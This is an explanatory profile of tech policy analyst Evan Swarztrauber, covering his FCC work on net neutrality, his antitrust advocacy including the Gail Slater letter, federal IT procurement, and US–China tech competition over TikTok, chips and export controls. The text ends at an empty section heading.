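# Evan Swarztrauber on AI regulation, Big Tech and China

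## From net neutrality to a technology podcast: his career and first views on regulation

Evan Swarztrauber is an American technology policy analyst, consultant and podcast host. He advised two Republican members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates US telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. He later became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center technology think tank in Washington, formerly called the Lincoln Network. He began hosting its podcast, The Dynamist, in late 2022 and has interviewed many of the people now arguing over AI law on it.

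The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists Swarztrauber's specialty as broadband and telecom policy on its profile page, *Evan Swarztrauber*. His first big regulatory fight was over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike. AI has since revived part of that fight, the question of whether states may regulate a technology if Washington declines to.

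### Career

Swarztrauber worked on political campaigns in New York City and as a staffer in the New York State Assembly before joining TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank that opposed the FCC's net neutrality rules. SXSW's *Evan Swarztrauber*, a speaker listing for a March 2017 event, gives his title as communications director of TechFreedom. He also hosted the group's Tech Policy Podcast from its first episode, *Introduction*, in which he interviewed TechFreedom's president, Berin Szoka.

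He then went to the FCC to work for Commissioner Brendan Carr. FAI's profile gives no start date, but he can't have joined Carr before August 2017, when Carr took office. On September 30, 2019, he became policy adviser to the chairman, Ajit Pai. The trade reporter John Eggerton, who covered the move, described his job under Carr as media adviser (Eggerton, in *Swarztrauber Takes Over as Pai Policy Adviser*). Swarztrauber told Eggerton in an email that he was proud of his small part in Carr's work on 5G infrastructure and on telehealth for low-income patients.

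After leaving the FCC, he became a senior vice president at AxAdvocacy, a public affairs agency. He then founded CorePoint Strategies, which consults on technology and telecommunications policy, the field he also writes about. FAI's profile of him lists no clients of either firm, so readers cannot tell from it whether a client stood to gain from what he recommends.

His affiliations have changed recently. He has a newer podcast, *The Center Edge*, from the Digital Progress Institute, which lists him as a senior fellow and says he "previously hosted The Dynamist." The institute's biography doesn't mention FAI, but FAI's profile still lists him as a senior fellow and host of *The Dynamist*.

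### The fight over broadband, step by step

Under American law, the FCC's power over a communications service depends on how the service is classified. Title II of the Communications Act of 1934 covers telecommunications services, which for most of the law's history meant telephone service. A Title II company must serve anyone who asks on just and reasonable terms, and the FCC can regulate its prices. Providers of information services, which fall under Title I, have few such duties. The legal fight over net neutrality has been almost entirely about which class broadband belongs to.

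The FCC first tried to impose net neutrality without Title II, adopting rules in 2010. Verizon sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court threw out the main rules because the agency was treating broadband companies like telephone companies without classifying them that way. According to a commentary in Fortune (2017), the 2010 rules stopped providers from charging websites for traffic inside their networks, but the six largest got around this by charging at the point of entry. In this account, they refused to widen the connections there until access slowed for millions of people, while their lawsuits gradually eliminated every legal basis for the rules except Title II.

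In February 2015 the FCC, under the Democratic chairman Tom Wheeler, voted 3–2 to put broadband under Title II. The order banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing traffic) and paid fast lanes, and added a general conduct standard for other practices that might do harm. TechFreedom joined the lawsuit against the order and lost in 2016.

Opponents said the FCC had broken with a settled consensus. In a statement attacking a later version of the rules, which the FCC published in 2024, the writer argued that FCC chairs from both parties had all kept broadband under Title I for almost twenty years. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since telephone companies had Title II duties for their DSL lines until 2005.

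Pai's FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, again by a 3–2 vote. The repeal order returned broadband to Title I, kept little beyond a duty to disclose network practices, and barred states from writing their own net neutrality rules. Carr voted with Pai, and his *The Title II Debate Was Settled When The Internet Didn't Break* later described the 2015 order as a failed two-year experiment that gave the agency power to micromanage the internet, including prices.

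That bar was an attempt at federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law outright by statute, and courts will set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one. An agency can preempt state law only with authority Congress has given it.

On October 1, 2019, the day after Swarztrauber started in Pai's office, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *Mozilla v. FCC*. The judges upheld the repeal, deferring to the agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but sent some questions back to the agency, including the effect on public safety. They struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had given up most of its authority over broadband by moving it to Title I, and the court held that the agency could not stop states from regulating what it had no power to regulate itself. Providers could still challenge individual state laws for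 conflicting with federal policy.

California had passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. Internet providers sued to block it, and in 2022 another federal appeals court refused, for much the same reason as in *Mozilla*. The law also restricts some plans that exempt chosen services from a customer's data limit. In response, AT&T dropped its version of those plans nationwide in 2021, saying that the internet does not stop at state lines.

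The FCC, back under Democratic control, restored the federal rules in April 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck them down. The Supreme Court had ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so the judges interpreted the law themselves and found that broadband is an information service. Carr, by then chairman, had dissented from the 2024 order, and Broadband Breakfast's *Net Neutrality* coverage reported that the agency was certain not to appeal. California's net neutrality law remained in place.

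### What he argued in 2017

Swarztrauber's fullest account of his own views is in the Brookings podcast *Net Neutrality, the FCC, and the Digital Divide* (2017), recorded that February, weeks after Pai became chairman. Swarztrauber was still at TechFreedom. The other guest was Nicol Turner-Lee, a fellow at Brookings.

He started by narrowing the disagreement, saying that nobody wants Comcast, which owns NBC, to block Disney's programs or slow them down until viewers give up. He supported a ban on blocking and malicious throttling but opposed Title II, which he thought gave the FCC far too much discretion, especially through the general conduct standard. TechFreedom, his employer, made the same distinction in *Title II is Not Net Neutrality* and accused activists of using the popular phrase "net neutrality" as a codeword for utility regulation.

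His main borderline case was zero rating. T-Mobile, for example, let its customers stream video from partners such as Netflix without using up their monthly data. On a strict reading, this violates net neutrality because the provider favors some traffic over the rest. Swarztrauber preferred to call it free data and saw it as ordinary competition between carriers, though he acknowledged that it puts an obscure video site with no T-Mobile deal at a disadvantage against Netflix. He was also open to paid priority for live sports and online games, where delays ruin the product, and thought the FCC could police such deals case by case.

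Swarztrauber based these positions on a general rule that regulators should act on "the actual harm that is being committed." He said Title II had instead come about because of concern about hypothetical harms. He counted perhaps two serious violations in twenty-one years of the commercial internet, compared with 300 pages of regulation. When Turner-Lee spoke of innovation freedom, he offered the term "permission-less innovation," the idea that people should be able to launch new products without asking the government first.

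The count of two is open to dispute. The slowdowns that Fortune described affected millions of customers, and they count if net neutrality covers the point where traffic enters a provider's network. Waiting for proof of harm also works badly when a company never gets started because it can't pay for a fast lane, since there may be no complaint to investigate. Still, the collapse that activists predicted after the 2017 repeal did not happen, which partly supports his view that the 2015 rules went further than necessary.

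He wanted Congress to pass a net neutrality law, because laws last longer than regulations. He told Brookings it was "absolutely crazy" that one election could undo everything a chairman had done. He described a deal that Republicans had offered before the 2015 vote, which would have given the FCC authority over net neutrality but not Title II, and he was optimistic that the two parties could still agree on something close to it. They never did, and the federal rules changed three more times, in 2017, 2024 and 2025, much as he had feared.

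He also wanted companies that do the same thing to follow the same rules. Verizon had bought AOL and was buying Yahoo to compete with Google in advertising, so he thought it silly to hold Verizon to a stricter privacy standard than Google. He thought the standard should depend on whether the data was sensitive, not on which company held it.

He said less about state law, but he objected that Wheeler's FCC had tried to nullify state laws on whether cities could build their own broadband networks. He attributed this to the same problem of legal authority. He disliked most city-run networks but accepted them in places private companies would not serve, such as a remote Alaskan town.

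### Back to the FCC in 2025

By 2025 Carr, Swarztrauber's former boss, was chairman of the FCC and had asked the public which of its rules to scrap, in a proceeding named "Delete, Delete, Delete." Swarztrauber and Luke Hogg, director of technology policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), signed the think tank's reply, *Eliminating Regulatory Burdens at the FCC* (2025), which quotes Carr approvingly three times.

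Much of the reasoning repeats what he argued in 2017, when he complained that a radio station could not buy a failing newspaper because the FCC still saw the market as it was in 1975. In the filing, he and Hogg ask the agency to delete the limits on radio ownership and the rule that keeps any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39 percent of American households. They write that broadcasters have only 20 percent of monthly television viewing, compared with 44 percent for streaming services, which face no such cap. They also apply his test of actual harm to a proposal to make more companies report network outages, asking for evidence that the voluntary system was failing.

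More recently, Swarztrauber and Hogg have argued that television station owners need to merge to have a chance against Big Tech, the largest American technology companies. They compare the market value of all broadcast television, roughly $40 billion, with Google's $2 trillion. In 2017, Swarztrauber had cited Google mainly as a reason to treat Verizon more leniently.

The paper mentions net neutrality in one sentence, which says that several states now want to regulate broadband prices and impose "burdensome 'net neutrality' rules." It asks the FCC to drop or loosen a requirement that broadband companies win a special carrier status, often from state regulators, before they can receive certain federal subsidies, because states can use that process as leverage. It does not ask the FCC to preempt those states. In 2017 Swarztrauber objected that a federal agency had overridden state limits on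 public networks, and here he objects to states regulating private ones. It is hard to draw a general view of state and federal power from these objections, but both reflect a preference for private broadband with light rules.

He returned to the net neutrality years in a conversation with Nick Solheim, the chief executive of the conservative group American Moment, which FAI republished as The Dynamist's *Tech Politics in the AI Age w/Nick Solheim* (2025). According to FAI's summary, he drew on his time at the FCC to explain how conservative thinking about technology regulation had shifted. American Moment's summary, *Anti-Trust In The AI Age (ft. Evan Swarztrauber)*, mentions the "net neutrality frenzy" and a conservative awakening to Big Tech's influence. Both titles mention AI, but the summaries and the filing do not, so these sources are not evidence that he draws a lesson for AI from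 the broadband fight.

Other people have linked net neutrality to AI, but they draw opposite conclusions. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024) argues that powerful AI companies make open access to networks more urgent and that Title II is the way to protect it. Pai revisited the dispute in American Compass' podcast episode *The Net Neutrality Panic with Ajit Pai* (2026). Its producers present the dispute as a case study in regulatory overreach and political panic, with new significance now that AI matters so much to the economy.

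### The Dynamist

The podcast began on December 21, 2022. In the opening episode, The Dynamist's *Make America Dynamist Again w/ Zach Graves* (2022), Swarztrauber and the Lincoln Network's executive director discussed whether America had lost its inventive edge and what China's rise meant for free-market thinking. Episodes since then have usually been interviews of about an hour with one or two guests.

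Guests on *The Dynamist*, the podcast of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), come from government, business, journalism and other think tanks. The episode list for late 2025 includes the Republican senator Joni Ernst, two executives of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a former official of President Biden's White House. FAI's own people appear most often, as guests in seven of the twelve episodes between mid-September and the end of December.

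Much of Swarztrauber's public record on AI consists of these episodes, but inviting a guest shows only that he thought the guest worth hearing. He once moderated a debate, listed by FAI, among four people on whether TikTok's Chinese owner should have to sell the app or face a ban, and he could hardly have agreed with all of them. Other people host some episodes. In October 2025 an FAI colleague, Josh Levine, led a panel on the space industry, and Nathan Leamer, Swarztrauber's predecessor in Pai's office, interviewed Carr.

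The written episode descriptions also may not reflect Swarztrauber's own views, since they are unsigned and often state a guest's case with some force. In the description of the Andreessen Horowitz episode, the argument that lawmakers should regulate the misuse of AI and leave its development alone is the two executives' position. The description of the 2025 year-end episode describes net neutrality as dying "this time probably for good." Swarztrauber may well think so, but the line is not attributed to him.

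His own opinions are more likely to be in the recordings, where he does more than ask questions. One listener complained in an October 2024 review of FAI's *The Dynamist* that the host "talks too much" and leaves his guests too little time.

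## Big Tech's power, antitrust and government contracts, 2021 to 2026

During the net neutrality fight, activists accused internet providers such as Comcast of threatening free speech and competition. By early 2021, many conservatives were accusing Big Tech of the same thing. After a mob attacked the US Capitol that January, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump. Allen (2021) recounted in *What You Need to Know About Big Tech's Crackdown on Trump, Parler* that Google and Apple then removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores, and Amazon suspended its web hosting.

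Free-market conservatives had long told unhappy social media users to build their own platform. Parler's founders had done so, but they still relied on Apple and Google to distribute the app and on Amazon to host it. The companies said Parler was failing to remove posts that incited violence. Parler sued Amazon under antitrust law, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Antitrust expert talks about Parler's antitrust lawsuit against Amazon* asked whether the companies now had too much control over political discourse. Antitrust law was poorly suited to this complaint, because breaking up Google would not have made Apple or Amazon carry Parler.

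Some Republicans wanted to use it anyway. At the Conservative Political Action Conference a few weeks later, Representative Ken Buck said conservatives would never get "a fair shot" from these companies and called for breaking them up. He argued that with more competitors, at least one would treat conservatives fairly, ProMarket (2021) reported. The conservative site Townhall (2021) noted that Republicans complained mostly about censorship and Democrats about economic concentration, and that this difference had stalled bipartisan legislation. Even so, 21 Republican senators voted to confirm Lina Khan, a leading advocate of tougher antitrust enforcement, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to The Intercept (2021). In *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative*, Mark Meador, later a Republican FTC commissioner, starts from conservatives' distrust of big government and counts a deep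 aversion to concentrated power among conservatism's basic values.

Swarztrauber discussed this history with Nick Solheim in 2025, including Parler, Google's dominance of search and fights over content moderation. According to The Dynamist, they also examined whether conservative support for antitrust was "a genuine policy evolution or short-term political expediency." The Dynamist's summary doesn't give Swarztrauber's answer, and American Moment says only that the pair "unpack the conservative case for antitrust enforcement," so his signed work is better evidence of where he stands.

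### The letter for Gail Slater

American law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it from winning or keeping one by shutting out rivals, for example through contracts that keep a competitor's product off people's phones. The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division both enforce that law.

On February 10, 2025, Swarztrauber and 13 others urged the Senate to confirm Gail Slater as head of the Antitrust Division. He said he "led" the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter in Support of Gail Slater's Nomination* (2025), and he signed it first. The other signers included Solheim and an executive of the conservative group Heritage Action, as well as Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group that works mostly with the left.

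The signers praised three Justice Department cases. They wrote that the department had proven that Google used exclusive contracts to monopolize search, and that it had "compelling evidence" that Google also monopolized the technology for buying and selling online ads. They also backed its suit against Apple for using control of its app store to extract excessive fees from developers. The advertising claim was still unproven at the time. In the Senate's copy, *Nomination Endorsement for Assistant Attorney General for the Antitrust Division*, the supporting footnote cites only the department's press release announcing the suit. Two months after the endorsement, a federal judge found Google liable in the advertising case. The Republican senator Josh Hawley greeted the ruling with "Finally" in *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom*.

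The letter does not mention censorship. Its arguments about prices, fees and exclusive contracts do not depend on how the platforms treat conservative posts, so Swarztrauber's support for antitrust seems to be more than a reaction to Parler. But he also needed wording that progressives would sign, and complaints about the treatment of conservatives might have put them off.

### Khan and Slater on his podcast

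Swarztrauber interviewed Khan in April 2025, after she had left the FTC, and Slater that July. The episode descriptions show what he raised but not how hard he pressed his guests. With Khan he discussed her legacy, what her critics may have misunderstood and where her movement might go. The Dynamist introduced her as someone whose critics included Elon Musk and the *Wall Street Journal*, which ran more than 80 editorials against her approach, while Elizabeth Warren and JD Vance both supported it. With Slater he discussed what she meant by "America First Antitrust," how it differed from Biden-era enforcement, and how antitrust relates to national security.

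Khan and Slater can sound alike. In the Harvard Gazette's *Shielding Americans from corporate 'tyranny'* (2025), Khan described opposition to monopoly as "a governing philosophy" that treats concentrated power as a threat to freedom. In her first formal speech in office, *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*, Slater argued for protecting liberty from both government and corporate tyranny, according to the summary in Abbott's *Justice Department Introduces 'America First Antitrust' Policy* (2025).

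Khan and Slater differ more over rules. Khan's FTC tried to impose an economy-wide ban on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival employer. Slater presents herself as a "cop on the beat" who goes after violations without blocking harmless deals or adding burdensome regulations, according to UnHerd's *MAGA's ideological antitrust battle* (2025). Some of this contrast comes from their jobs. The FTC has broader power to write rules, while the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, as WilmerHale's *One Year into a New FTC* (2026) explains. Slater also treated platforms' suppression of speech as an effect of monopoly power. Steptoe's *America First Antitrust* found that Biden's enforcers had not made this a central concern, though they pursued many of the same companies.

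Slater's approach is closer to what Swarztrauber wanted for broadband in 2017, when he asked the FCC to judge practices case by case and act on actual harm. He campaigned for her appointment, but there is no published statement from him comparing her with Khan.

### What became of Slater and the cases

The Senate confirmed Slater in March 2025 by 78 votes to 19. She soon faced criticism over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment. The division had sued to block the deal before she arrived, when Omeed Assefi was its acting head. Hewlett Packard Enterprise cited national security in news releases but not in its legal filings, and UnHerd reported that intelligence agencies had raised no objection to the suit. Slater had left the division by the spring of 2026. The headline of a Townhall column from about that time begins "With Omeed Assefi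 in Charge" and describes America First antitrust as "alive and well."

The big cases ended less dramatically than either side had expected. According to The Dynamist's year-end summary, by December 2025 Google had lost two of them but avoided a breakup, and Meta had won its case entirely. In the search case, the judge restricted Google's exclusive contracts but let it keep its Chrome browser. Swarztrauber's letter had asked for "a just and pro-consumer conclusion" without naming a remedy, so it does not show whether he would consider that outcome a success.

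The alliance behind tougher enforcement also weakened. Ahmari (2025), a populist writer who had welcomed the agreement between left and right, declared it over that August ("so much for that") after interviewing Khan. Khan cited Trump's tax cuts for the rich and cuts to Medicaid as proof that his program was not populist. These events show how much the policy depended on a few appointees, but they don't settle whether Republican support for antitrust was sincere.

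### The free-market objection

Many economists and conservatives never accepted the turn toward antitrust. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, accused some Republicans of wanting to "weaponize antitrust" to punish companies for supposed sins. ITIF's *"Khanservatives" Are Wrong About Big Tech* (2024) includes Vance's call to break up Google as a "threat to democracy" among its examples. Koopman and Rosenbaum (2021) made a related complaint that the first Google suit reflected President Trump's and Attorney General William Barr's ideas about technology more than how technology works.

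The industry's main defense is that its products are cheap or free. The campaign Don't Break What Works (2025) made this argument the day after Swarztrauber's letter, while praising Slater's commitment to long-standing antitrust principles. This argument draws on the Chicago school, a tradition in economics and law that judges business conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, above all on prices, which makes it hard to see how users are harmed when a search is free.

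The letter's signers answer that Google's hold on advertising technology raised prices for advertisers and cut revenue for the people who make online content, and that consumers ended up paying for both. They thus accept the Chicago school's test and argue that Google fails it, whereas Buck's complaint about fair treatment would need a different test.

Swarztrauber has not published a direct reply to ITIF, but he had its president, Robert Atkinson, on the podcast in June 2024. According to The Dynamist, Atkinson disputes the belief that small businesses are more innovative than large ones. Swarztrauber does not seem to think size is bad in itself either, since he wants to let television station owners merge so they can compete with Big Tech. The harder question for him is how enforcers should treat a company like Meta, which critics consider too powerful but which won in court.

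### Age verification and the app stores

In February 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published *On the Internet, No One Knows You're a Dog*, a paper on online age verification. FAI's page for the paper names no author, but its profile of Swarztrauber lists the paper among his articles, so he was at least a co-author. According to the paper, new cryptographic methods let people confirm their age without disclosing sensitive personal data. In one such system, a trusted organization checks a person's age once and issues a digital credential. Websites can then verify that the person is old enough without learning who they are.

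The paper recommends doing the age check in the phone's operating system or app store, partly because this would cost smaller firms less than building their own systems. It "does not advocate for new age verification mandates per se." The recommendation would help small developers, but it would also give Apple and Google, which removed Parler from their app stores, another way to control access to apps.

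Critics doubt that the technology can solve the problem. Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) complained that a New York state senator had cited the paper to promote an age verification law, despite the paper's caution about mandates. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin agrees that such a system is fairly straightforward to build, but in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification—and Its Limitations* he calls the legal, economic and social obstacles "formidable, and possibly insurmountable." FAI's summary mentions critics' concerns about cost and anonymity, but its answer is mostly technical.

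### Federal software

Swarztrauber's most forceful writing about corporate power is about government purchasing. The federal government spends about $100 billion a year on information technology. In *The $100 Billion Question Nobody's Asking*, Swarztrauber and Hogg (2025) say the purchasing system serves large software companies instead of taxpayers and federal workers, which they call "institutional capture." Their worst example is the Department of Veterans Affairs' new health records system, which has cost $16 billion, may reach $50 billion and still can't schedule appointments properly.

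They describe how an agency gets stuck with one supplier as its work, data and staff training come to depend on that company's software. The license terms are so complicated that officials can't be sure a routine change, such as moving to cloud services, won't violate them. If the agency cuts its spending or plans to leave, the company may announce an audit and threaten large charges for missing licenses. Renewing the contract ends the dispute. Swarztrauber describes these "surprise" audits in an op-ed he wrote alone, *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), and accuses Oracle of using them as a scare tactic.

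Swarztrauber and Hogg support the SAMOSA bill, which would require agencies to list all the software they own and get independent assessments of their licenses. A reliable list would make an agency harder to pressure with the threat of an audit. They also want more open-source software, which no single company controls, and more technical experts on the government's own staff. In his solo op-ed, Swarztrauber asks Congress to renew the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays the upfront cost of replacing old systems and recovers the money from later savings. The fund's authorization expired in December 2025, leaving it unable to spend up to $200 million.

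Other reporting broadly supports this. ProPublica found that Microsoft strengthened its hold on federal business and shut out competitors by giving agencies free security upgrades and consultants to install them. In *How can DOGE fix federal IT?*, Grotto (2025) cites estimates that the government pays two to four times what private companies do.

Some of the op-eds' numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Swarztrauber and Hogg write that agencies spend 80 percent of their technology budgets on "obsolete legacy systems," but two weeks earlier The Dynamist had described the same 80 percent as the cost of running and maintaining all systems, many of them outdated. Swarztrauber also contrasts the modernization fund's 80 percent success rate with 13 percent for large government projects. The fund chooses which projects to support, and smaller projects are easier to finish, so the gap doesn't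 prove that the fund's method works better.

Vendors may also be less to blame than he suggests. The Cicero Institute's *Government Modernization Is Not a Software Problem* attributes the failures mainly to poor implementation and warns that better tools and more engineers will not be enough. Swarztrauber and Hogg partly agree, since they fault agencies for fearing risk and lacking expertise. Although their headline refers to "Big Tech," the companies they criticize by name are Oracle and SAP, which are not usually counted as Big Tech.

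### AI and the established companies

Swarztrauber also cites AI as a reason to support the modernization fund. He says agencies need money to move to cloud-based, modular systems before they can use the AI applications already available to private companies. That move could free agencies from an old supplier or tie them to a new one. ProPublica has warned that officials now promote AI in nearly the same language that the Obama administration used for cloud computing, and it treats that earlier transition as a cautionary tale.

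Swarztrauber does not say in his signed work whether AI will strengthen the largest companies or help new ones overtake them. The closest he comes is the Slater letter's line that "a competitive marketplace is vital" to America's lead in AI. The established companies start with an advantage. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta make up 28 percent of the S&P 500, according to D'Agostino (2026). Mintz (2025) reported Slater's argument that antitrust had opened markets to newcomers before and had helped bring about advances from semiconductors to smartphones.

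In June 2024 Swarztrauber interviewed the journalist Adam Rogers about "co-opting disruption," another way that large companies can stay dominant. Rogers had written about the practice, in which a large company gains influence over a startup and steers it away from products that might compete with the large company's own. Regulators worry about "killer acquisitions," in which a company buys a rival to remove a threat, but when a startup is co-opted it survives and there is no merger for regulators to block.

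Regulation can protect large companies as well. Regulatory capture means bending rules or agencies to serve the companies they are meant to govern. One form is a rule that only big firms can afford to follow. A safety report that costs $1 million is trivial for Google but could use up a startup's budget. Opponents of a 2024 California AI bill said its compliance costs would favor established companies, and The Dynamist's description of an episode Swarztrauber hosted included their argument. Startup investors now make a similar case against other AI laws.

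Swarztrauber has not made that argument about AI under his own name. The closest he comes is the age verification paper, which expresses concern about costs to smaller firms.

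## Competition with China: TikTok, chips and AI, 2024 to 2026

A month after the Slater letter, Swarztrauber testified at a federal hearing on China's semiconductor industry. *Section 301 Investigation on China’s Acts, Policies, and Practices* (Swarztrauber, 2025) gives his most detailed argument about China, which is mostly about tariffs. He wrote in the first person and had no co-signers, though he began by describing what FAI believes. The hearing took place on March 11, but FAI's page is dated March 18.

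### The semiconductor case

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) respond to unfair practices by foreign governments. USTR first investigates, collecting written comments and questioning witnesses. In a case like this one, it can impose tariffs or other import limits only if it finds that the practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden or restrict American commerce. USTR opened this case in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, to examine whether China was trying to dominate the semiconductor industry.

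Silicon carbide wafers are thin discs on which companies build chips that can handle high voltages. Electric cars, power grids, radar and missile defenses depend on them. Swarztrauber argued that China was subsidizing its wafer producers so that they could sell below cost until American and allied companies went out of business, as he said it had done with solar panels, LED screens and lithium-ion batteries. The United States would then depend on Chinese supplies, which would be especially dangerous in a war.

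He welcomed the 20 percent tariff on all Chinese goods but asked for a "significantly higher and targeted" tariff on these wafers and on finished products containing them. He also wanted USTR to investigate how Chinese state-linked companies use third countries to evade American trade restrictions and hide their ownership. He asked the government to favor American-made wafers in its purchases, especially for the military.

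He mentioned AI only once, in the request about third countries. He called the rise of the Chinese AI startup DeepSeek a "potential example" of China using "shell games in Singapore" to avoid sanctions and steal intellectual property, but added that more facts were yet to come.

According to USTR's *PRC Semiconductors 301 Investigation Hearing Transcript* (2025), a Treasury official asked Swarztrauber, as a telecommunications expert, for evidence of harm to industries such as telecommunications. He cited a fall in wafer prices from $1,500 to $500 and growth in Chinese patents and market share. He called this circumstantial evidence and offered to send more, but gave no example from telecommunications. Jeff Ferry of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which also wanted tariffs, gave more specific figures, saying that the American chipmaker Qorvo had bought a silicon carbide business for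 $260 million in 2021 and had just sold it for $115 million.

These losses were real, but prices also collapse when too many companies build factories at once. USTR's findings are stronger evidence of intent. Its staff counted more than 100 Chinese industrial plans for semiconductors over 25 years, and the last published target was 56 percent of international sales.

Ed Brzytwa of the Consumer Technology Association told the same hearing that tariffs raise prices and do not move supply chains. Swarztrauber's testimony partly answers him by arguing that American trade policy had for too long put "short-term savings and consumerism" ahead of security. In the Slater letter, he and the other signers had counted higher costs for consumers against Google, but here he was willing to let consumers pay more to keep an industry at home. He also wanted to protect wafer production for uses "we cannot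 yet imagine," although in 2017 he had objected to broadband rules based on hypothetical harms. National security may justify the difference, but he didn't explain how he would decide when it does.

USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), issued on December 23, found China's conduct unreasonable and harmful to American commerce but delayed any tariff increase. It set a new tariff of zero percent, which will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. The tariff covers many kinds of chips, as well as wafers treated for electronic use, and is added to an existing 50 percent tariff on Chinese semiconductors. USTR took no action on third countries or government purchasing. President Trump had agreed to a trade truce with China seven weeks earlier, and JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip* explains that the delay lets him adjust the rate when the truce expires.

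### The TikTok debate

Swarztrauber moderated the TikTok debate in April 2024, the same week President Biden signed a law requiring the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Debate* (2024), more than 170 million Americans used TikTok every month and seven million businesses relied on it for some or all of their income.

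Michael Sobolik, a China specialist, and Matt Stoller, who later signed the Slater letter, took part alongside two opponents of the law, Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute and Mike Godwin, a lawyer who had worked at TikTok. Supporters of the law described it as a narrow response to the risk of Chinese surveillance and propaganda, similar to existing limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters. In a separate article, Sobolik argued that the algorithm was the main danger and that ByteDance could easily get around any safeguards short of a sale.

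Opponents raised First Amendment objections and warned that the government might later use this power against X or Truth Social. Huddleston was still making a version of this argument two years later in Harvard University's *What Would the Founding Fathers Think of TikTok* (2026), where she pointed out that Congress had named one app but worded the law so that officials could apply it to other companies.

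The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the Supreme Court upheld the law because it concerned who controls the company, not what people say on the app. The ruling settled the constitutional challenge but not Huddleston's worry about how presidents might use the law. By the Foundation for American Innovation's count, President Trump rescued TikTok by executive order five times in 2025, which shows how much depends on the president even after Congress has acted.

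Shortly before the debate, Swarztrauber had also discussed the bill with Nathan Leamer and with Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, in an episode that the Foundation for American Innovation lists. Neither listing gives his own view on a forced sale.

### Chinese models and American chips

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Swarztrauber discussed it the next month with his colleague Josh Levine and Charles Clancy, chief technology officer of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Clancy thought America's main weakness was that its government could not put AI to use. He blamed slow purchasing, agencies that work in isolation and fragmented regulation. The complaint about fragmented regulation also comes up in the fight over state AI laws.

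Clancy's team had found that Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were beating American ones on important benchmarks. Companies in other countries can run and adapt these models on their own machines, so China could gain influence by giving them away, even if the best American models are stronger overall. Clancy proposed federal laboratories for frontier AI, ambitious research contests and incentives for private companies to work on public problems. According to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation, the three discussed whether democracies could keep up with authoritarian governments without copying them, but the summary doesn't attribute an answer to Swarztrauber.

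The plan also called for keeping advanced computing power from foreign adversaries. The main tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, supports that goal but complains that the administration has not followed through.

His main example is the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under earlier export controls. Its fast memory makes it useful for running AI models for many users. The administration blocked sales in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. If the chip endangers national security, a fee does not reduce the danger. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* episode on the H20 covered the ban and the fee.

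In September 2025 Swarztrauber interviewed Oren Cass, a sharp critic of the sales who founded the conservative think tank American Compass. They compared Nvidia, by then worth $4 trillion, with Intel, the only large American company that makes its own advanced chips. In August the government had announced that it would take a 10 percent stake in Intel in exchange for about $10 billion in grants it had not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production. Cass supports government help for chip manufacturing, and had recently written about Nvidia's exports and possible antitrust problems.

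Swarztrauber had praised the CHIPS Act in his testimony, so he and Cass agree on part of this. There is less evidence of his views on Nvidia. His remark about DeepSeek suggests that he wants the government to stop Chinese companies from evading export controls, but licensed sales don't evade those controls, so the remark doesn't show whether he opposes such sales.

Supporters of the sales hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group doubts this will work, because Beijing has spent years trying to end that dependence. An opinion writer in The Washington Times made a different case in May 2026, arguing that buyers will smuggle chips if they can't get them legally. Smuggling does occur. A federal prosecutor in Texas announced the interception of $160 million worth of Nvidia chips on the same day in December 2025 that Trump announced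 Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* episode on the H200.

The same opinion writer claimed that export controls fail because China needs only one smuggled chip to copy the design. This is much less convincing, because a copied design is of little use without the machines to manufacture it, and American controls cover those machines too. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026), Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, said these limits had kept China a couple of generations behind and that American companies had plenty of other places to sell.

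As of mid-2026, the United States allowed some sales of advanced AI chips to China but still withheld the best ones, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department approved exports of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Moretti (2026), in *U.S. chip policy on China*, reported that the government had approved H200 exports on January 13, with a fee of 25 percent. Beijing decided to block H200 imports, according to CSIS's *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China*. That decision weakens the argument that Washington can keep China dependent by selling it more chips.

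### Rare earths and Wi-Fi

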